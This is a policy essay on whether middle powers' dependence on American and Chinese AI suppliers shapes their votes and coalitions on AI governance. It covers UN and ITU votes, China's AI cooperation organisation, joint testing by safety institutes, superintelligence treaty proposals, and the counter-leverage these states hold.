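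Some customers of American suppliers may have liked the panel but stayed away from the vote because they feared Washington's reaction. Only 121 of the 193 members took a recorded position, leaving 72 that did not. Absence is common at the Assembly, though. At the same meeting in February, members voted on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. United Nations records give 114 votes in favour, one against (the United States) and 19 abstentions, so 59 members took no recorded position. The 13 extra absences from the panel vote could have many causes, and they would be a small group even if all of them were customers who feared Washington.

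The same comparison shows that states could easily abstain. Nineteen abstained on the text about former Soviet republics, but only two abstained on the panel. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that American allies in Europe, Asia and elsewhere voted in favour, along with Russia and China. The vote was open, so the United States could see how each of them voted. Fear of a supplier state should have more effect in an open vote than in a secret ballot like the ITU's 2022 election.

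Paraguay's no vote is hard to attribute to its technology suppliers. Its neighbours Argentina and Brazil buy from the same American cloud and chip firms, but neither voted no. Paraguay is the only South American state that recognises Taiwan instead of China, and its conservative government was on good terms with the Trump administration. Political closeness to the United States is a more likely reason, but it is not a reliable predictor either, since Argentina did not vote no even though its president, Javier Milei, was among Donald Trump's closest foreign allies.

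Only one state besides the United States voted no, so the vote can't show whether states that buy American technology were more likely to side with Washington than other states were. China, Russia and Iran, which rely much less on American suppliers, did not vote no either.

Later that month India hosted the next AI summit, and close to 90 countries and organisations, including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed its New Delhi declaration. The declaration emphasised wider access to AI and relied on voluntary cooperation. Many governments that had opposed Washington at the UN agreed with it in New Delhi within about ten days. Their suppliers had not changed, so the difference must be due to the wording of the two texts.

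### Founding members of China's AI organisation

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. No country formally announced that it would join until 16 July 2026, when 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. The organisation will have its headquarters there. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) gives the organisation's purpose as international cooperation and global governance that make AI "beneficial, safe and fair".

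AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Xinhua also names Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan.

Microsoft found that DeepSeek's strongest foreign markets were Belarus, Cuba and Russia. Political conflict with the United States probably explains both DeepSeek's strength there and the three governments' decisions to join a Chinese-led organisation, although dependence on Chinese technology would produce the same pattern. All three countries are under American sanctions, and American AI companies do not offer their services there, so people have more reason to use Chinese models. Their governments also had reasons to join such an organisation long before DeepSeek existed.

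Africa offers a rough check on whether states that depended on Huawei networks were more likely to sign in Shanghai. About 38 of its 54 states were Huawei customers, by the rough estimate used for the 2022 ITU election. Only ten African states signed, so at least 28 of the 38 did not. Ten African states picked at random would include about seven Huawei customers, so even if eight or nine of the signatories were customers, that would be only weak evidence that customers were keener to join.

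Serbia, Belarus and Russia are the only European founders that AsiaOne names. Its list does not include Germany, which has Chinese equipment in more than half of its radio network, or Hungary, which also kept its market open to Huawei.

Brazil and Indonesia are the most interesting founders because the United States and China both court them. Each has large Huawei networks and relies on American cloud services, chips and online platforms, so dependence could explain a decision to join or to stay out. Indonesia had signed its trade agreement with the United States only five months earlier, and evidently did not think its commitments there barred it from a Chinese-led AI organisation. Brazil had signed the Paris statement, which the United States did not sign, and had blocked the WTO moratorium in Yaoundé. Both governments seem more inclined to join whatever is on offer, as long as it does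 not bind them too tightly, than to follow a supplier.

Signing a founding agreement is a stronger commitment than endorsing a declaration, but joining the organisation does not stop a member from buying American chips or working with the UN panel. The obligations of membership will become clearer when the organisation asks its members for money or adopts rules they would have to apply.

### AI at the ITU conference in Doha

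The ITU's resolution on AI, Resolution 214, dates from 2022. The United States and Canada jointly proposed it, alongside a separate European proposal. Four years later the United States wanted to rewrite it. *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, a CircleID commentary published a week before the Doha conference opened in November 2026, describes the American draft, which would have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (the Trump administration's name for all AI), deleted references to shared concerns, and prohibited the ITU from supporting work on AI governance, regulation and ethics.

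No other state put its name to this draft. Canada had supported the United States in 2022 but did not do so in 2026. Its companies still used American technology, but the American position had changed. The commentary lists five modest rival proposals from the African, Arab and European regional groups, from Australia, and from China, India and Vietnam together. Of the five, only Australia's came from a single state. Australia is an American treaty ally that uses American cloud services and bans Huawei from 5G, yet it preferred its own text to the American one. Alexander describes Europe and the Trump administration as cooperating at the ITU despite strained relations elsewhere, so the separate European text probably reflects a disagreement about AI rather than a wider quarrel.

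The proposal from China, India and Vietnam is the most surprising. Neither India nor Vietnam relies mainly on Chinese suppliers for its 5G networks, and India has banned many Chinese apps, yet both signed a text with China. None of Huawei's large customers in Asia, such as Indonesia, Thailand or Pakistan, joined them. If countries sided with their suppliers, we would expect nearly the opposite list. Three countries are too few for a firm conclusion, and India and Vietnam may have joined mainly because they agreed with the text.

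Governments settled the matter by consensus. Gibson (2026), in *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*, reports that they agreed to promote secure and interoperable use of AI, support international standards, and help developing countries build skills. This press summary uses the term "AI" and does not mention governance or ethics. The United States may therefore have gained something on the substance despite losing on the name, but the summary is not enough evidence to be sure.

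CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that 179 of the 194 member states attended and 158 signed the Final Acts. The ITU restricted the provisional text to authorised users. The 21 states that attended without signing did not necessarily object to the AI resolution, because each signature covered the whole agenda, including submarine cables and lunar communications.

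### What a cheap vote can show

None of these texts imposed a direct cost on a supplier. The UN vote did not change Nvidia's chip sales, and the panel's reports are not binding. A critic could fairly say that governments opposed Washington because they risked nothing by doing so, and would behave differently if a rule threatened their supplies.

A government gives up nothing by signing a symbolic text, but it also gives up very little by abstaining. If customers were anxious to please the United States, they could do so most easily in symbolic votes. Strüver's "anticipatory obedience" should appear in such votes, because a nervous customer does not need to know exactly how its supplier state would respond. Very few governments abstained on 12 February, which is evidence that few felt this anxiety.

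This record is weaker evidence of what middle powers would do under pressure. Supplier states have little reason to use their leverage on texts with no consequences, and their customers know this. Dreher and colleagues found that American aid had more than twice as much effect on UN votes the State Department considered important as on other votes. If technology works in a similar way, dependence would have almost no effect on routine declarations, even if it would have a large effect in a serious dispute.

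Even without an American threat, a government might also oppose a rule that hurt its own country. If an international agreement required developers to delay each new model by six months for safety testing, American firms would lose revenue, and the countries that use their models would wait six months longer for improvements to services they already pay for. Governments faced no such drawback in the declarations of 2023 to 2026, so the declarations are a poor guide to support for binding limits on AI.

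A dispute over tax shows how quickly a government can retreat when its policy costs American suppliers money. Canada had planned a 3 per cent tax on the revenue that large digital companies earn from Canadian users. The first payments, due on 30 June 2025, would have come mostly from American firms and totalled about $2 billion, because the tax applied back to 2022. On 27 June Trump broke off trade talks over the tax, and two days later Canada said it would repeal it. The following February Canada joined the statement welcoming the UN's AI panel. Canada had the same suppliers in both cases, but in June the United States had threatened its access to the American market, which Canada depends on for about three-quarters of its exports. The threat did not involve cutting off cloud services, chips or models.

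## Proposals for a middle-power coalition on AI safety

In January 2026, seven months after Canada gave up its digital tax under pressure, Prime Minister Mark Carney told the World Economic Forum that middle powers should stop facing such pressure alone. He argued that when they negotiate one by one with a great power, they "compete with each other to be the most accommodating" (Carney, 2026, *Davos 2026*).

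Politicians, officials and researchers have proposed joint action on AI, ranging from shared testing methods to a treaty backed by economic sanctions. Most of the milder proposals would place almost no burden on AI suppliers, so supplier states have little reason to object.

### Political calls for joint action

Carney wants middle powers to form a different coalition for each issue and share the cost of becoming less dependent. On AI, he said Canada was working with like-minded democracies to avoid having to choose between "hegemons and hyper-scalers" (the largest cloud companies). He proposed no limits on what those companies may develop or sell.

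Kendall (2026), Britain's technology secretary, made a similar case in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*. She wanted middle powers to invest together in parts of the AI industry where they are strong, and to cooperate on security and standards. Britain had agreed on a technology partnership with France in 2025 and was already working with Canada on AI security. But she called pausing AI a "double betrayal" of British talent and interests, and said closer work with other countries would not weaken ties with Washington. William Hague (2026), a former British foreign secretary, went somewhat further and recommended agreements and shared norms on new global threats.

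Some researchers want middle powers to build or buy AI together. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) argues that a country that adopts American or Chinese systems risks data theft and interrupted service, while one that avoids them may fall behind economically and militarily. It proposes that mid-sized economies develop advanced AI jointly. That would give American companies a new competitor, but it would also add another developer to the AI race, which is a problem for a coalition that wants to slow it.

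Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) suggests that governments set aside a fixed share of their purchases in areas such as telecoms and defence, and open those tenders to each other's suppliers. European Union authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and works, so 1 per cent would be about €20 billion. This would take substantial business from suppliers outside the coalition. However, the proposal aims to reduce dependence on those suppliers, and the purchases would improve safety only if the contracts included safety requirements.

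### Joint testing by the safety institutes

Governments already cooperate on testing. Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* records that the group dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025 and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator.

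Members compare methods and sometimes run tests together. In 2025 Britain, Singapore and Japan led an exercise on AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. The exercise covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guide to good practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in July 2026, when members met in Seoul. The guide advises outside evaluators on choosing tests, drawing out a model's best performance and recording the results. It does not cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, or how to interpret results. It sets no pass mark, so no developer has to delay or change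 a product because of it. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), further guidance will focus particularly on agents.

Testing before release could burden suppliers more, because a serious finding might delay a product. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) does such testing but has no legal power to demand access to a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) cites a report that in September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. The institute regained access after 17 days. Even a close ally's voluntary testing therefore depends on the supplier state.

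Germany decided in June 2026 to set up its own AI security institute, which will work with partners towards common standards. Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, notes that the government has yet to decide what happens when its researchers discover a serious risk. The network's members could strengthen their position by requiring suppliers to give testers access to any model they sell in members' markets. This binding rule would burden suppliers, and no member could rely on American support for it.

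### Treaties against superintelligence

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* makes the most ambitious proposal, a treaty that middle powers could start without the United States or China. Superintelligence means AI that far surpasses humans at nearly all intellectual work. Members would join a system for verifying that nobody was developing it, such as one drafted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. They would restrict exports of AI hardware and software, as well as imports of AI services from non-members.

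The treaty would set a penalty for each forbidden step in AI research, starting with tighter export controls and rising through targeted sanctions and embargoes to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. The import restrictions would immediately cost American and Chinese suppliers customers and deprive those customers of services they use every day.

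The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of both world GDP and world population. The European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together produce well over a quarter of world output but have less than a tenth of the world's people. Adding India would be enough to meet the population threshold. Without India, they would need a group such as Indonesia, Brazil, Pakistan and Nigeria, three of which helped found China's AI organisation in July 2026. The population threshold therefore gives large developing countries much of the say over whether the agreement takes effect.

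*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a rival design, in which the United States and China lead the coalition and verify each other's compliance. Other states might join its governing council if they have significant power or specific leverage over AI development. The agreement would hurt suppliers even more by stopping their most ambitious work. But the suppliers' own governments would impose the limits, so middle powers would not have to defy anyone.

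Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) recommends that Britain use its G20 presidency to seek safeguards against losing control of AI, but it too considers the support of the United States and China essential. Middle powers could help such an agreement without threatening either superpower. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for research proposals worth around $10 million, suggests that they could act as independent evaluators and neutral parties for verification.

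### What supplier states can withhold

The United States can restrict chips, and the export rule that it published and withdrew in 2025 would have traded them for policy commitments. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) gives the terms. Through 2027, a country subject to the cap could have received chips with a total processing performance of 790 million. One Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, has a rating of 15,824 on this scale, so the limit was

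790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 50,000 chips

A government that committed to protecting the chips in line with American security interests could have had its limit doubled.

Other licence rules remain in force, and some cover a data centre's customers as well as its owner. Federal Register (2026) describes a January rule requiring companies that apply to sell certain chips to China to list remote users linked to China, Russia, Iran and several other places. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that Chinese-headquartered companies need a licence for advanced chips even at sites outside China. Since 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the United States has also required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. A data centre operator in Malaysia may now have to choose between serving Chinese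 customers and getting more chips from Nvidia.

The United States can cut off models much faster than chips. In 2026 the American developer Anthropic gave governments and institutions in 15 partner countries access to Mythos, then its most advanced model. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that Washington ordered the company to end all foreign access less than two weeks later. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order arrived on 12 June and covered every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order applied to Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, a public model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The government later lifted the restrictions.

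Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in American export controls. The order is not evidence that Washington would withhold models to punish a country for its vote, because Anthropic believed the government was concerned about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and American customers lost access too. A developer could more easily cut off a single country if it already knew where its business customers were based.

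American officials also use AI exports to win customers. Under the American AI Exports Program, groups of companies offer foreign buyers packages of hardware, data, models, cybersecurity and applications, which the program describes as a "menu". Groups of companies had submitted 78 applications by the end of June 2026, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury notes that approved packages may receive priority in export licensing and referrals for federal financing.

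A package can save a small ministry from assembling a system itself. It may also make the ministry more dependent on its supplier, because replacing the model could mean changing the security software and applications built around it. Chinese firms won many telecom customers with a similar combination of equipment and finance.

The United States could also use membership of the groups it leads as leverage. Pax Silica, an AI supply-chain initiative, has 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the European Union. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter saying that signatories cannot also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters, which reported the draft in August 2026, could not establish whether the department would send it. The immediate target was China's AI organisation, which Kazakhstan had joined as well as Pax Silica,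 but the wording is broad enough to cover an independent coalition of middle powers.

### Why downloaded models are harder to take away

A closed model runs on computers that the developer or its cloud partner controls, and either can refuse a customer's requests. An order like the one Anthropic received in June could stop future downloads and updates of an open-weight model but would not disable copies customers already had.

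This is why Brookings recommends open-weight models as a fallback. Their value as a fallback depends on what Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy call the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open or cheap alternatives. If the gap is six months, a country that loses access to the best model goes back six months. If it grows to several years, the country could lose important abilities in science or cyber defence. In the scenario they call "Chokepoint World", AI advances quickly and the gap is large, so the United States has the incentive and the ability to restrict access.

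The fallback also requires chips. A hospital that already runs an open model on its own servers could continue for years, but a country would need more chips to expand such services, and the US government could restrict sales of American ones.

Open weights both protect a safety coalition and create a problem for it. If members discovered that a downloaded model could help people make weapons, they could not recall it either. Gorsky points out that attackers can get open models on the same terms as everyone else. The proposed treaty's import restrictions would work against an online service, but poorly against a file that thousands of people had already copied.

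### What middle powers can withhold

American AI companies also depend on other countries for machines, memory, sites and customers. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy consider control over part of the supply chain valuable in almost every future they examine. The table compares the main sources of counter-leverage and gives rough estimates of how quickly each would take effect.

| Counter-lever | Main holders | When AI companies would notice | American hold over the holders |
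|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | Netherlands | After a year or more | NATO protection, American parts in the machines |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | Within months | American troops, licences for Korean plants in China |
| Energy and data-centre sites | Canada, Gulf states, Malaysia | At their next expansion | Supply of chips, and in most cases defence |
| Consumer markets | European Union, Britain, Japan, India | When a rule takes effect | Tariffs, and for most of them defence |

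Lithography machines use light to print circuits on silicon. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the type needed for the most advanced chips. If it stopped deliveries, chipmakers could keep using the machines they had, and the first losses would fall largely on Taiwan and South Korea, where most leading factories are. American export rules also cover some foreign equipment made with American technology. The Netherlands has so far sided with Washington by refusing to let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China. A NATO member seems very unlikely to restrict these exports to put pressure on the United States over AI safety, especially while Russia is at war in Europe. Restricting them would be more useful for enforcing an agreement that Washington had accepted.

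High-bandwidth memory sits beside the processor in an AI chip package and feeds it data. South Korea's SK hynix and Samsung make most of it, so a halt in supply would quickly hold up production of new AI chips. But the American firm Micron also makes it and would be willing to supply their customers. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* reports that both Korean companies now depend on annual American licences to send chipmaking tools to their plants in China. American troops also help deter North Korea, so Seoul could probably halt supply only in an extreme dispute.

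Brookings argues against using either product as a threat, because that would invite the confrontation middle powers want to avoid. It sees mutual dependence as a reason for both sides to show restraint. Critics might object that this dependence restrains nobody if an embargo would never happen, but the United States would have reason to be cautious if it merely doubted that the Netherlands and South Korea would keep cooperating after it had cut off their access to its models.

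Governments can withhold energy and sites with less provocation, since planning permission is a domestic matter. Canada could, for example, require a data centre to accept safety inspections in return for electricity. The company could build in Texas or the Gulf instead, so one host has little bargaining power. Several hosts with the same conditions would have more, but the Gulf states might not join because they rely on American protection and want American chips for their own projects.

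Middle powers' most usable leverage against their technology suppliers is their consumer markets. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that has no leading developer but can still influence how companies deploy models and what they must demonstrate. The European Union has already used its market to impose binding rules on the most advanced AI through its AI Act.

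Britain's recent conduct suggests that a country can rely on American defence and still resist American pressure on technology policy. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) reports that Britain kept its digital services tax despite American pressure, and in June 2026 banned under-16s from social media. The American embassy warned that the ban would burden American firms. Canada, an equally close ally, gave up its digital services tax, probably because it depends far more on the American market, which takes only around a fifth of Britain's exports.

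Governments can use market access to secure testing and safeguards for products on sale, but this gives them much less control over what companies develop. A developer that dislikes Europe's conditions can keep a model out of Europe and continue to use it in California.

### Would a binding agreement survive American pressure?

Pessimists about a coalition have a strong case, because a member would lose chips or services immediately, while every country would share the benefit of safer AI whether it had joined or not. Brookings expects even a moderate coalition to provoke a reaction, such as new conditions on chip licences, stricter terms in cloud contracts, pressure through security ties and tariffs on semiconductors. Projects meant to reduce dependence are also exposed. Noetra, a Japanese effort to build models for robots and factories, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors.

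Other commentators doubt that middle powers can organise. In The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), Gideon Rachman writes that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and expects AI to make this worse. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) describes coordination as close to impossible under current conditions and recommends that governments prepare for the opportunity an AI crisis might create.

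Supporters reply that these are reasons to act together. Suppose 15 states adopt a rule, and Washington would accept the lost sales and diplomatic damage of cutting off three of them. Each state cut off loses $10 billion. A state that adopted the rule alone would almost certainly be cut off, but a member of the group has a 3 in 15 chance, so its expected loss is $2 billion.

Washington could undermine this calculation by naming its three targets in advance. Each would then face the full $10 billion loss and might withdraw. Washington could then name three more, having lost nothing on threats it did not have to carry out. To prevent this, all 15 members could agree beforehand to share the losses, at $2 billion each, whichever states Washington chose.

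The superintelligence treaty relies on members imposing penalties together, which is supposed to spread any retaliation among them. But a superpower could still single out one member. Compensating that member would be a more reliable protection, though German voters might not want to pay for South Korea's lost chips, and no fund could replace American troops.

Joint action can also reduce the loss itself. Brookings recommends shared stocks of chips, software that can move between clouds, and purchases from a wider range of suppliers. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) similarly concludes that middle powers were stronger when they worked together in past cyber crises. These measures would help members even if they never agreed on a safety rule, so governments have a reason to start before settling the harder questions.

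The pessimists' strongest argument is that these projects take too long. Noetra does not expect to have its model for robots until around fiscal year 2030, and the European Union's planned AI "gigafactories" will not open until about mid-2028. Gaia-X, Europe's earlier attempt at a shared cloud, produced years of standards work but no rival to the American providers. Supporters can point to Airbus, which became a serious competitor to American aircraft makers. Brookings attributes the difference to Airbus having its own capital, clear responsibility for delivering a product, and customers who placed binding orders.
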